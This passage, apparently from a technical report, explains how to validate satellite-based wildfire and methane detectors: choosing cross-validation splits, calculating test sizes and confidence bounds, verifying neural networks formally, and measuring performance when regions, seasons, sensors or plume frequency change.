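The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, point out that the simulations by Wadoux and colleagues also showed random splits to be far too optimistic when the labelled points were clustered. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended those simulations, using forest mass in the Amazon basin. They found that random splits worked for evenly spread data, and that splitting by blocks was too pessimistic except when the model had to predict for a new region.

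The proposed method imitates the intended use. The tester measures how far the places where the model will be used are from the nearest training point, then splits the data so that test points are similarly far from their nearest training points. This gave reliable estimates in every case but one. When the model was applied to an entirely new region, both this method and the split by blocks gave estimates that were too optimistic.

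Some of the disagreement is about purpose. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches for models of spatially structured data* (2023) distinguishes between measuring the accuracy of one finished map and judging how well a model will predict where no representative test data exist. An alert service needs both, because a fire chief wants to know how many errors to expect in Oregon next summer, while an assessor wants to know whether the detector has learned to recognise fire or only certain places.

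The right split therefore depends on where and when the detector will work.

| Intended use | Split that imitates it |
|---|---|
| Watching known gas sites | Train on earlier images, test on later ones of the same sites |
| Finding new leaks in a country with labelled sites | Hold back whole sites, with all their images |
| Moving to a new region, as from Chile to Oregon | Hold back whole regions, then test in the new one |
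| Covering an area with evenly spread labels | Random split, with copies and overlapping tiles kept together |

The York network falls into the third row. Its 1,000 test tiles came from the same South American dataset as its training tiles, so its score on them is little evidence of how well it works in Oregon. Most of that evidence comes from the later tests.

MARS needs the first two rows, because it both watches known sites and searches for new ones. Růžička and colleagues consider their split of the EMIT data by date closer to real use. They reserved images from 2024 for choosing settings and for testing, and trained on images from before and after that year. A network can therefore train on a later image of a site and be tested on an earlier one, which never happens in operation. A stricter test would use only images later than all the training data. Reporting results for new sites separately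 would also show how much the network's performance depends on having trained on the same sites.

Vanunu and colleagues used both kinds of separation. They tested in the Balkans, the Middle East and Nigeria, where they had not trained, and in Spain, Portugal, Germany and Turkey, where they had trained on other days. Separating by day is weaker than separating by year, because a large fire can burn for weeks.

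When the intended use lies in between, developers can report scores from both a random and a spatial split. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports both and treats them as bounds on the true performance. Performance could still fall below the lower score, since the Amazon simulations showed that a classifier can do worse in a new region than on any split of the old data.

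A probability sample becomes practical once a detector has a fixed area to cover. For Oregon, testers could draw scenes at random from all those the satellites take in a fire season and examine every alert in them. This would measure false alarms in the proportions the fire service will encounter. It would be an inefficient way to measure misses, because most of the scenes would contain no fire. To measure misses, testers could draw fires at random from the fire service's records, within each size class and type of land, and check whether the detector reported each one that the satellite had been in a position to observe.

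## How much confidence tests and proofs can give

Even a random sample can mislead through luck. A detector that misses one fire in ten will find every fire in a random sample of ten about 35% of the time. An assessor therefore needs to know how large a test must be to make luck an unlikely explanation for a good result.

### What a test without failures supports

Suppose a detector fails in a share *p* of cases, and testers try it on *n* independent cases drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, they find the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

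(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works for small *p* because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/*n*. The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that a detector that passed meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

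The York team requires the network to find 95% of fires, so *p* is 5%. A network exactly at that limit would find 58 fires in a row 5.1% of the time and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. The smallest sufficient test is therefore 59 fires without a miss, and each miss raises the number of fires needed.

| Misses in the test | Fires needed to support 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
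| 4 | 181 |
| 8 | 286 |

The last row applies to the first York test, which had eight misses. That test would support the requirement at 95% confidence only if at least 286 of its 1,000 tiles contained fire.

The smallest test is also a poor choice because good detectors often fail it. A network that finds 97.5% of fires, and so has half the permitted miss rate, would find all 59 fires in that test only 22% of the time. It would have about a 70% chance of passing a test of 286 fires that allows eight misses. Testers should choose the number of fires and allowed misses in advance, since adding fires until the result looks good undermines the calculation.

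York's requirement also applies separately to each kind of terrain, cloud cover and season. Testing all five land types would take at least 295 fires in total, which is practical. Testing all 1,800 combinations of conditions in the operating domain would take more than 106,000.

### The Oregon calculation

The limit on false alarms requires a larger test because the network examines so many tiles that contain no fire. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the satellite moves over the ground at 7.14 kilometres a second and takes an image of 2,100 by 1,575 pixels every five seconds. It would therefore cross Oregon's 470 kilometres from north to south in about 66 seconds and take about 13 images. Each image contains about 1,430 tiles, so the network would examine about 19,000 tiles per pass.

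The York team does not give the number of passes. One hundred a month is a reasonable assumption, since eight satellites in the planned orbits would cross the state in daylight roughly that often. Then:

- tiles per month = 100 × 19,000 = 1.9 million
- permitted rate = 52 / 1.9 million, or about one false alarm per 37,000 tiles
- fire-free tiles needed without an error = 3 × 37,000, or about 110,000

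The first York test produced no false alarms on its 1,000 tiles. Even if none of those tiles had contained fire, this result would support only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below one in 333. At that rate, the network could raise 5,700 false alarms a month.

The answer depends heavily on the number of passes and on how the false-alarm limit is interpreted. Each image covers a narrow strip, so 100 passes would photograph the whole state only about three times a month. The table compares this with daily coverage, and the limit of 52 with Oregon's share by land area.

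| False alarms allowed per month | Clean tiles needed, 100 passes a month | Clean tiles needed, whole state every day |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 110,000 | 970,000 |
| 1.4 | 4.1 million | 36 million |

The calculation also treats the limit of 52 as a long-run average. A network that averaged exactly 52 false alarms a month would exceed 52 in almost half of all months. To stay within the limit in 95% of months, it would have to average about 41, and supporting that rate would take about 140,000 clean tiles.

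Other assumptions concern the tiles. Testers must draw them at random from those the satellites will photograph over Oregon, and must know that none of the tiles contains a fire. Each false alarm must fall within one tile. Most importantly, the errors must be independent, so that a mistake on one tile does not make a mistake on another more likely.

Independence is unrealistic here, since 110,000 tiles amount to only 77 images, and the tiles in an image share the same weather and sunlight. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with:

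effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of tiles per image and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on tiles from the same image. If *ρ* is only 0.01, 110,000 tiles give as much information as 7,200 independent ones, and the test needs nearly 1,200 images instead of 77. Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from a test in which the classifier makes no errors, so they have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

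York's requirement for the classifier partly avoids this problem because it counts images with a false alarm, not individual alarms. One hundred passes produce about 1,300 images a month, so the limit is one image in 25, and about 76 images without false alarms would support it. These images should come from different days and places, because the same factory roof may cause an error on every pass. But counting images this way would hide much of the burden on the fire service, which might receive 30 false alerts from one image of a city.

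### Weighting errors by expected use

A large test set can still contain the wrong mixture of cases. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that substituting the measured failure rate for the true one assumes that every input is equally likely to occur. He adds that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate, which makes an unrealistic mixture more damaging.

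Software engineers call the expected mixture of uses the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a reliability model on it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often each cell will occur, and estimate how often the network errs within it. The overall probability of a wrong answer on a random input is then:

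P(error) = Σ (share of use in cell *i*) × (error rate in cell *i*)

The York network's trouble with cities shows why the weights matter. Suppose cities make up 1% of Oregon's tiles, and the network raises a false alarm on one city tile in 100 but only one in a million elsewhere. In a month of 1.9 million tiles, it would raise 190 false alarms in cities and two everywhere else. A random test of 1,000 tiles would include about ten from cities and would produce no false alarms about 90% of the time. Testers would get a better estimate by examining many thousands of city tiles and giving the result a weight of 1% in the overall false-alarm rate.

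Estimating how often the classifier misses fires requires a different profile, based on where fires burn and how large they are when a satellite passes. Both profiles are estimates. If cities actually made up 2% of the tiles, the number of false alarms would almost double even though the network had not changed.

Dong and colleagues also distinguish tests that measure reliability from tests meant to find faults. York's independent verification images are meant to find faults, so the share that failed is not an estimate of the failure rate over Oregon.

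The model also uses robustness, which here means how often the answer stays correct when an image changes slightly. Many earlier methods check whether any small change can cause an error. Dong and colleagues instead estimate the proportion of small changes that do, because every practical application accepts some risk. Each test image then gives more information, but only if the correct answer is the same for all the slightly changed versions. For fire detection, the changes must be very small, because brightening a single pixel can turn an image without a fire into one with a fire.

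Dividing the inputs into cells is also hard for images. A York tile contains 6,912 numbers, from 48 by 48 pixels in three wavelength bands. Splitting the range of each number in two would create 2⁶⁹¹² cells, so developers have to group images by a few features, such as land type and season, or sample from a compressed description of the images. Averaging may then hide errors that depend on some other feature. The inputs are easier to divide for a threshold rule that has only a few, and an engineer can read from the code where its answers change.

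### Discounting for doubtful labels and samples

The bounds so far assume that the testers know the right answers. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method for building safety cases in which reviewers look for reasons to doubt each claim. They would ask whether an unreliable system could also have passed the tests, and whether the testers had judged the results correctly.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, put numbers on such doubts using subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps lack of knowledge separate from evidence of failure. For *r* passes and *s* failures, the method divides an assessor's opinion into three parts that add up to 1:

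- belief *b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The expected success rate is *b* + *u*/2, which treats success and failure as equally likely in the unknown part, *u*. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) applies this approach to safety requirements.

Take a requirement to find 98% of fires and a test with 39,800 passes and 200 failures. The measured recall is 99.5%, and sampling error alone leaves only a 5% chance that the true figure is below 99.44%. Now suppose that the assessor has 99.25% trust in the labels and the same trust that the images represent real use. Multiplying the two gives a combined trust of 98.5%. The method multiplies belief and disbelief by this figure and moves the remainder into uncertainty:

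| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.44% |
| After the doubts | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | about 97% |

The expected recall still meets the target, but its lower bound no longer does. The discounted result provides only as much evidence as about 130 perfectly trusted tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same quality would hardly change this, but checking the labels would.

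The weakness of this method is that few people could defend a combined trust figure of 98.5% over one of 97%, yet using the lower figure would reduce the expected recall to 98.0% and remove the whole margin. The coin-toss assumption is also arbitrary. If a labelling rule overlooks faint fires and the network has learned to overlook them too, the network misses nearly all of the unlabelled fires, not half. The calculation is most useful for showing how little doubt it takes to cancel the confidence gained from a large test.

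In a smaller test, sampling error takes up more of the margin between the measured recall and the requirement. In a traffic-sign example, the German research organisation Fraunhofer lowers a measured recall of 98% to 96% to allow for sampling error, then to about 95% because the network's confidence scores may be inaccurate. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas above give a lower bound of 94.9%, so this test would narrowly fail to support a 95% requirement even if every label were correct.

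Burton and Herd (2023) explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that a confidence interval covers the variation between samples, but the test results cannot show that the samples were independent or came from the right population. Showing that requires a separate argument about how the testers collected the samples.

### The limits of testing any software

No feasible amount of testing can show that software has a very low failure rate, whether a person or a machine produced it. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To support a claim of less than one failure per billion hours, the software must run for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without failing. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

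Combining several separately written programs does not reduce the testing needed, because showing that they fail independently takes just as much. The same applies to a network backed up by a threshold rule. If each missed 5% of fires independently, together they would miss only 0.25% of fires. The real figure is likely to be higher, because faint fires are hard for both to detect. Supporting the 0.25% figure directly would take a test on about 1,200 fires in which at least one of the two detected every fire.

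Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities that describe an assessor's beliefs. If the assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees *T* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is:

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After a year without failure, the chance of another year without failure is only one half. A stronger claim has to be based on more than the operating record.

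For conventional software, engineers can also draw on design review, traceability and proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify claims of extremely low failure rates, but it can reduce the testing needed to support a more modest claim.

Suppose an assessor of the Oregon detector is already 90% confident that its false-alarm rate is no more than a tenth of the limit. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the assessor's belief is that the rate is just above the limit. About 30,000 clean tiles would then make the assessor 95% confident that the rate is within the limit, compared with 110,000 tiles in the earlier calculation. For a threshold rule, part of the initial confidence could come from reading the rule and understanding the sensor, but for a network, most of it has to come from other tests.

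*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines how assessors can justify their beliefs about a learned classifier before adding operational data. Possible evidence includes independent tests, robustness analyses and development records. Earlier results for the same classifier, in the same configuration and conditions, can also count as long as the assessor does not reuse them as operational data. Retraining the classifier weakens the support this evidence provides.

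The York targets are still within reach. A 5% miss rate and 52 false alarms a month are much less demanding than one failure in a billion hours, and satellite archives contain enough images of Oregon for a test of the required size. The main expense is establishing what was on the ground when the images were taken.

### Proofs about a wildfire network

Proof can cover more cases than any test, even for a neural network. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A program called a verifier then proves that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds an input for which it does not (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

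*veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes a project to verify a wildfire detector that the Israeli company Elbit Systems is developing for aircraft. One network picks out suspicious patches in infrared images, and a second decides whether each is a fire. Most research on verification concerns whether tiny changes to an image can alter the network's answer, but the team found that potential customers had limited interest in this. They wanted a guarantee that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same situation.

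Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, report the first large set of results, for the second network. It has 92,481 weights and compares two patches of 25 by 25 pixels, one from before the suspected fire and one from the current image. The team took a real background *b*, added a simulated fire *t*, and multiplied the fire's strength by a factor *α*. With *f* as the network's score, the condition was:

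*f*(*b* + *αt*) ≥ *f*(*b* + *t*) for every *α* from 1 to 2

Only *α* varies for a given background and fire. The team therefore added a layer in front of the network that turns *α* into an image. This let an existing verifier search the whole range of *α*, including values that tests would miss.

The second property concerned blur. A young, distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and each sensor spreads the fire's heat over the neighbouring pixels slightly differently. The team required the score to stay above the alert threshold for every permitted combination of the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, its intensity and the amount of blur. The verifier could not handle the manufacturer's blur formula, so the team trained another small network to approximate it.

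| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire never scores below the original | 1,134 (56%) | 877 (44%) | 0 |
| The network detects the fire under all permitted blur | 548 (27%) | 212 (11%) | 1,251 (62%) |

Each row adds up to 2,011 checks, although Refaeli and colleagues also give the number of blur checks as 1,698.

The network may still detect some of the fires in the 877 counterexamples, because a score can fall slightly and stay above the alert threshold. Where the proof succeeded, it gives customers the guarantee they wanted, that if the network detects the original fire, it also detects every version up to twice as strong. This guarantee is narrower than the condition in the 2022 paper, which compared every pair of strengths. A score could rise as the fire grew to 1.5 times its original strength and then drop at 1.8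 times without breaking the newer condition.

The 212 blur counterexamples are more serious because in each one the score falls below the threshold, so the network misses the fire. The team had used random simulations to choose the lowest fire intensity that the network should detect, but the verifier then found failures within the range the team had accepted. The developers are using counterexamples to decide which training images to add.

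Retraining the network means repeating the proofs, which takes a lot of computing time for blur. The checks on fire strength took under four minutes each on average, and about 126 processor-hours in total. A successful blur proof took more than two hours on average, and the verifier stopped unfinished ones after four hours. Together the blur checks used about 6,200 hours of graphics-processor time. The methane U-Net has about 72 times as many weights as this network, so the same approach may be impractical for it.

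Much also remains unproved about the Elbit system. The results do not cover false alarms or the first network, which could discard a fire before it reaches the second. The team has not yet verified the network that imitates blur, though that network's measured error was below the sensor's noise. The fire-strength formula assumes that readings rise in proportion to the fire's strength, which would not hold for an overloaded sensor like Landsat-8's over the Rim fire.

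Each proof also applies to only one background. Amir and colleagues defined a global version of the property, covering all possible fires and backgrounds, but neither paper proves it. If the 2,011 backgrounds were a random sample of those the aircraft will meet, the fire-strength property would hold for between 54% and 59% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. The verifier removes the need to sample fire strengths, but the claim about new backgrounds is still statistical and relies on the same assumptions about independence and expected use as an ordinary test.

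## Measuring what happens when places, seasons or sensors change

A statistical bound or a proof about a detector is useful only while the images the detector receives resemble those its developers examined. A difference between the two sets of images is called a distribution shift. These shifts are common in satellite monitoring because the ground, weather, instruments and events all change. Developers can measure part of the effect before release by creating such changes on purpose.

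### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain or season | A fire detector trained in Texas in spring works in Oregon in autumn | Unfamiliar ground causes false alarms or hides fires |
| Sensor | A methane detector moves to a new satellite, or one channel loses sensitivity with age | The same gas or ground gives different readings |
| Frequency of the event | Companies repair most of the leaks in a region | A larger share of alerts is false |
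| Appearance of the event | A detector trained on leaks from oil wells searches for leaks from coal mines | More misses |

Statisticians distinguish these changes by which probability they affect. Let *x* be an image and let *y* be 1 if it contains the event and 0 if it does not. New terrain changes P(*x*), the mixture of images. If the chance that a given image contains a fire, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same, this is covariate shift. If the event's frequency, P(*y*), changes but plumes and backgrounds look as they did before, this is label shift. A change in the event's appearance alters P(*x* | *y* = 1). A sensor change can alter P(*y* | *x*), since a reading that used to indicate fire may now come from warm ground.

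*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) also covers semantic shift, in which the detector is given a class of object that was absent from its training data. The study created both kinds of shift from one set of European land-use images. For covariate shift, it trained a network on the western half and tested it on the eastern half. For semantic shift, it trained on nine of the ten land-use classes and tested on the tenth.

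A test set drawn like the training set cannot reveal the effects of these changes, because its score is an average over only the conditions it contains. Suppose two networks give the same answers on every image of grassland, but one reports fire wherever there is snow. A test on grassland gives both the same score. Adding more grassland images makes that score less subject to chance, but does not test either network on snow. The York network's false alarms over cities were likewise discovered only when independent testers supplied pictures of cities.

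### Methane plumes at 697 new sites

The methane alert system provides one of the largest tests of performance in new places. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes MARS-S2L, the network that searches images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites. These satellites pass often but record only a few broad wavelength bands, so methane is harder to see in their images than in EMIT's. The network receives six bands from the new image and six from an earlier clear image of the same place, along with the wind, a cloud mask and a conventional methane map.

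The team trained MARS-S2L on images taken before 2024 and tested it on 43,529 images from 2024. Of the 1,289 test sites, 697 were not in the training data. At these new sites, the network found 78% of the plumes and raised a false alarm on 8% of the images without one, almost the same rates as at sites in the training data. Other detectors generalized less well to new places.

| Detector | Plumes found, familiar sites | Plumes found, new sites | False positive rate, familiar sites | False positive rate, new sites |
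|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-S2L | 79% | 78% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| MARS-S2L trained without simulated plumes | 63% | 47% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| CH4Net, an earlier network | 52% | 15% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Threshold on the conventional methane map | 80% | 69% | 71% | 65% |

CH4Net has the same basic architecture as MARS-S2L and was trained on the same images, but it takes fewer inputs. It found only 15% of the plumes at new sites, and this problem did not show up in its false positive rate.

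Simulated plumes account for much of the difference. The team took the methane map of a real plume, calculated how much light the gas would absorb, rotated the plume to match the local wind and inserted it into a clear image of another site. This let them train the network on plumes over ground where few or none had been recorded. The training also made the network more likely to report plumes, which doubled its false positive rate. The improvement is still real, because average precision, which summarises performance over all cutoff scores, rose from 27% to 45% at the new sites.

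The 78% figure comes from 227 plumes, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 72% to 83%, and a wider one if plumes from the same site resemble each other. Most of the new sites are oil and gas installations in dry, bright regions like those in the training data, which limits the figure as a guide to performance elsewhere. The test's 12 regions do not include Russia, which accounts for about 15% of the world's methane emissions from oil and gas production. Cloud, snow and dark ground make plumes hard to verify there, and would also make them hard to detect.

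To test other kinds of terrain, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues ran the detectors on 10,434 clear scenes from around the world, which they assumed contained no plumes. MARS-S2L reported a plume in 9.4% of them and CH4Net in only 2.0%, so CH4Net would look like the best detector if this were the only test. But a detector that stops raising alerts on unfamiliar terrain also stops raising false alarms, so a test of new terrain needs real events as well as empty scenes.

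### When plumes become rarer

A change in how often events occur is the shift whose effects are easiest to predict, because the calculation needs only arithmetic. The table shows the results for 10,000 images at a detection rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 8%.

| Images with a plume | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 780 | 720 | 52% |
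| 1 in 100 | 78 | 792 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 799 | 1% |

An analyst could find that half the alerts are genuine at one group of sites but only one in ten at another, and wrongly conclude that the network had deteriorated.

Something similar happened in the MARS-S2L test. One image in 18 contained a plume at the familiar sites, compared with one in 69 at the new sites, and the share of alerts that were true fell from 41% to 13%. If plumes had been equally common at both, the share at the new sites would have been 38%. The rarity of plumes therefore explains nearly all of the fall, and the unfamiliar ground explains only about three percentage points.

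Differences in how often plumes occur can reverse a comparison between regions. Syria had the highest false positive rate of the 12 regions, at 15.3%, but also the highest share of alerts that were true, at 51%. The United States had a false positive rate of only 4.2%, but only 27% of its alerts were true. These figures imply that about 18% of the Syrian images and 2% of the American ones contained a plume.

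The operator can compensate by raising the cutoff score. At a cutoff of 0.98 instead of 0.5, MARS-S2L found 58% of plumes across the test set and had a false positive rate of 1.2%. If one image in a hundred contained a plume, the higher cutoff would raise the share of alerts that are true from 9% to about a third, but the network would miss twice as many plumes.

The scores can also be corrected for a new frequency. If *s* is the share of training images with a plume and *s*′ is the share in use, then:

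new odds = old odds × [*s*′ / (1 − *s*′)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of images with and without plumes gives an image a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one image in a hundred contains a plume once the network is in use, the odds become 9 × 1/99, which is a probability of about 8%. The formula assumes that the original scores were accurate and that only the frequency of plumes has changed. It does not change the ranking of the images, so analysts would still check the same ones first.

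A successful alert system causes this shift itself. As companies repair leaks, plumes become rarer and a growing share of alerts is false. A buyer should therefore ask what share of alerts would be true at the lowest plume frequency expected during the contract.

### Fire detectors in new regions and seasons

Vanunu and colleagues tested two neural networks that detect fires from Europe's new weather satellite, Meteosat Third Generation, on three regions held out of training. The better network had an F1 score of 0.52 in the Balkans, 0.57 in Nigeria and 0.47 in the Middle East. The standard threshold products scored about 0.35 in the Balkans, no more than 0.34 in Nigeria and roughly 0.27 in the Middle East.

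However, weak fires were a bigger obstacle than absence from the training data. Germany was in the training data, but every detector scored below 0.41 there because the fires were weak. In Spain and Portugal, also in the training data, large and intense fires helped all the learned detectors score above 0.65. Comparing familiar regions with unfamiliar ones would therefore mix the effect of training with the difficulty of the fires. Developers can separate the two by training a second version on data that includes the held-out region, then running both versions on the same test images of that region, taken on dates not used in training. The difference between their scores measures how much leaving the region out of training lowers performance there.

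The effect of season is harder to isolate. In *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection*, Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli (2026) trained wildfire detectors for the American GOES weather satellites using CatBoost, which builds a classifier from a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They compared a version trained on about 66,000 fire pixels from two full years with two small versions, one of which used fires only from April and May. The table gives the precision of each.

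| Test region and months | 66,000 fire pixels, all months | 2,000 fire pixels, all months | 2,000 fire pixels, April and May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, March to May | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| California and Oregon, July to September | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Arizona and Utah, September to November | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Most of the drop came from having less data. Restricting the months added a further 0.04 to 0.08, but this further drop was as large in Texas as in California and Oregon, even though the Texas test images came from almost the same months as the restricted training data. Differences this small may depend on which 2,000 pixels the team sampled.

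The result was clearer in Georgia, where the restricted version found only 21% of the fire pixels in images from February to April, compared with 35% for the small version trained on all months. A developer with data from only one spring should not assume that its detector will work in late winter, let alone in autumn.

### A new or ageing sensor

Růžička and colleagues tested a change of sensor by moving their methane networks from EMIT to two other satellites, the German EnMAP and the Italian PRISMA. They had 239 labelled plumes from EnMAP and 466 from PRISMA, far fewer than from EMIT. They compared an unchanged EMIT network with one trained from scratch on the new sensor and with fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data, usually in much smaller steps.

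| Detector | EnMAP: F1 | EnMAP: leaks found, of 137 | EnMAP: false alarms | PRISMA: F1 | PRISMA: leaks found, of 143 | PRISMA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 44.4 | 70 | 2,132 | 31.6 | 90 | 5,032 |
| EMIT network, unchanged | 56.8 | 103 | 2,514 | 40.5 | 111 | 4,984 |
| Fine-tuned on the new sensor | 55.3 | 93 | 1,013 | 44.4 | 101 | 2,806 |
| Fine-tuned on both sensors | 59.3 | 103 | 1,951 | 42.1 | 107 | 3,715 |
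| Threshold on the methane map | 35.4 | 116 | 20,264 | 26.1 | 123 | 57,270 |

The F1 scores come from small tiles, and the other columns from 83 full EnMAP scenes and 115 full PRISMA scenes. On both sensors, the unchanged EMIT network did better than one trained from scratch on few examples. Fine-tuning improved it slightly, mainly by removing false alarms, though on PRISMA it also missed some leaks it had detected before. The gain on EnMAP from 56.8 to 59.3 may be slightly overstated, because the team had no separate data for deciding when to stop fine-tuning.

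The design of the inputs probably helped, because the matched filter's methane map uses the same physical units for every sensor and the network does not have to interpret the raw measurements. Růžička and colleagues chose this design partly to withstand small changes in calibration as a sensor ages, but did not report a test of ageing.

The detection rate in service was close to the test result for EnMAP but not for PRISMA. An ensemble of the EMIT networks found 74% of leaks in the EnMAP test and 73% of the known plumes during the first months of operation. On PRISMA, the figure fell from 79% in the test to 63% in service. Even a test on the right sensor may not predict performance in service if its scenes differ from those the operator later receives.

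A detector transferred to a new sensor can also do worse than one trained from scratch on that sensor's images. Pérez-Carrasco, Nasr and colleagues (2026), in *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing*, cite an earlier experiment that moved a detector from an aircraft instrument to EMIT. Its F1 score was 0.52 without retraining, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on EMIT from scratch. The best result, 0.88, came from first altering the EMIT images to resemble those from the aircraft. Aircraft images show much finer detail, which may explain the unchanged detector's low score.

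An experiment with the MethaneSAT satellite was inconclusive at the level of small image patches. Starting from a network trained on data from an aircraft instrument raised the F1 score from 70.5 to 72.7, but scores varied by about 5.5 points between training runs. The team had only 100 labelled plumes from the satellite, which lost contact with the ground in June 2025 after about 14 months in operation. Developers who plan to gather labels after launch may therefore not get enough before the satellite fails.

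### When the event itself looks different

Classifiers can miss more plumes when the plumes look different, and this may have happened at coal mines. In the first 11 months of operation, the methane networks for EMIT, EnMAP and PRISMA found 79% of known plumes from oil and gas sites but only 63% of those from coal mines. Růžička and colleagues point out that many mines lie in mountains, where plumes take different shapes, and that the training data contained few coal plumes. But the training data also contained few plumes from waste sites, and the networks found 81% of those. UNEP was also surveying coal mines systematically at the time, so its analysts may have found more of the plumes that the networks had missed, which would lower the measured detection rate for mines.

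Events can also become weaker. In trials in 2021 and 2022, researchers from Stanford University released methane at known rates as satellites passed over. MARS-S2L detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour, but only five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. At working sites in regions with many plumes, it detected at least 90% of plumes above 5 tonnes an hour.

A detector's overall detection rate depends heavily on the mix of strong and weak plumes. Suppose a detector finds 90% of strong plumes and 38% of weak ones. If 80% of plumes are strong, it finds about 80% overall, but if 80% are weak, it finds about 48%. Repairing the largest leaks would shift a region from the first mix towards the second. Reporting detection rates by plume strength lets a buyer calculate the overall rate for the mix they expect.

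### Large pretrained models

Some developers hope to avoid these problems with pretrained models, also called foundation models. They first train a large network on many satellite images, mostly without labels, and then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller labelled set. A network trained on images from much of the world might perform better in a new region.

*Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, a benchmark that pairs datasets from different regions, periods, sensors or sources and compares a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. *REOBench* (2025) damaged test images in 12 ways, including changes to their appearance and geometry. Across six tasks, performance fell by between less than 1% and more than 20%, depending on the model, the task and the type of damage.

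*Panopticon* (2025) tested the effect of changing sensors by training models on images from one instrument and testing them on images from another. When the change was between optical and radar images, the Panopticon model outperformed other multi-sensor models by 14% to 18% on average. Switching between optical and radar images was still among the hardest changes, because the two kinds of instrument measure different properties of the ground.

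Scores on ordinary test images are a poor guide to choosing a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Corley, 2026) simulated physical changes to the images and found that most of these changes substantially altered the ranking of the models. Published scores are also inconsistent between papers. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers and found 47 cases in which reported scores differed by at least five points for what the papers described as the same model and benchmark. In 18 of these, the gap was at least ten points. A buyer therefore cannot treat a published five-point lead as evidence that one model will work better in a new region.

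Pretraining also complicates the test. If the model was pretrained on unlabelled images of Oregon, holding Oregon out of the labelled data does not make it a new place for the model. This matters little if the detector will be used only in places covered by pretraining, but the test does not measure performance on a sensor or landscape absent from both the pretraining and labelled data. Developers should ask the model's supplier which places, dates and sensors the pretraining data covers.

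### Threshold algorithms under the same changes

Written rules also fail when conditions change. For example, the threshold on the conventional methane map, set to find about as many plumes as the network did, gave false alarms on 69% of plume-free images in the MARS-S2L test and on 93% of the scenes from around the world.

An engineer can explain these errors. The calculation compares two images of the same place on the assumption that only the methane has changed, so a change in the ground, a cloud shadow or smoke can look like gas. The errors are harder to correct, because no single limit separates gas from the other causes. Tightening the limit from 0.99 to 0.90 cut the false positive rate on the worldwide scenes to 28%, but the rule then found only 9% of the plumes in the main test, down from 79%.

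Solar panels can also cause false alarms in the matched filter, because they absorb some of the same wavelengths as methane. An engineer can confirm this from the panel's spectrum and use a map to exclude known solar farms, but someone has to keep the map up to date. A network can learn to ignore panels, but its developers must test whether it also ignores unfamiliar designs. Hot factory roofs cause false alarms in Schroeder's fire rule, and comparing the image with earlier ones removes only some of them.

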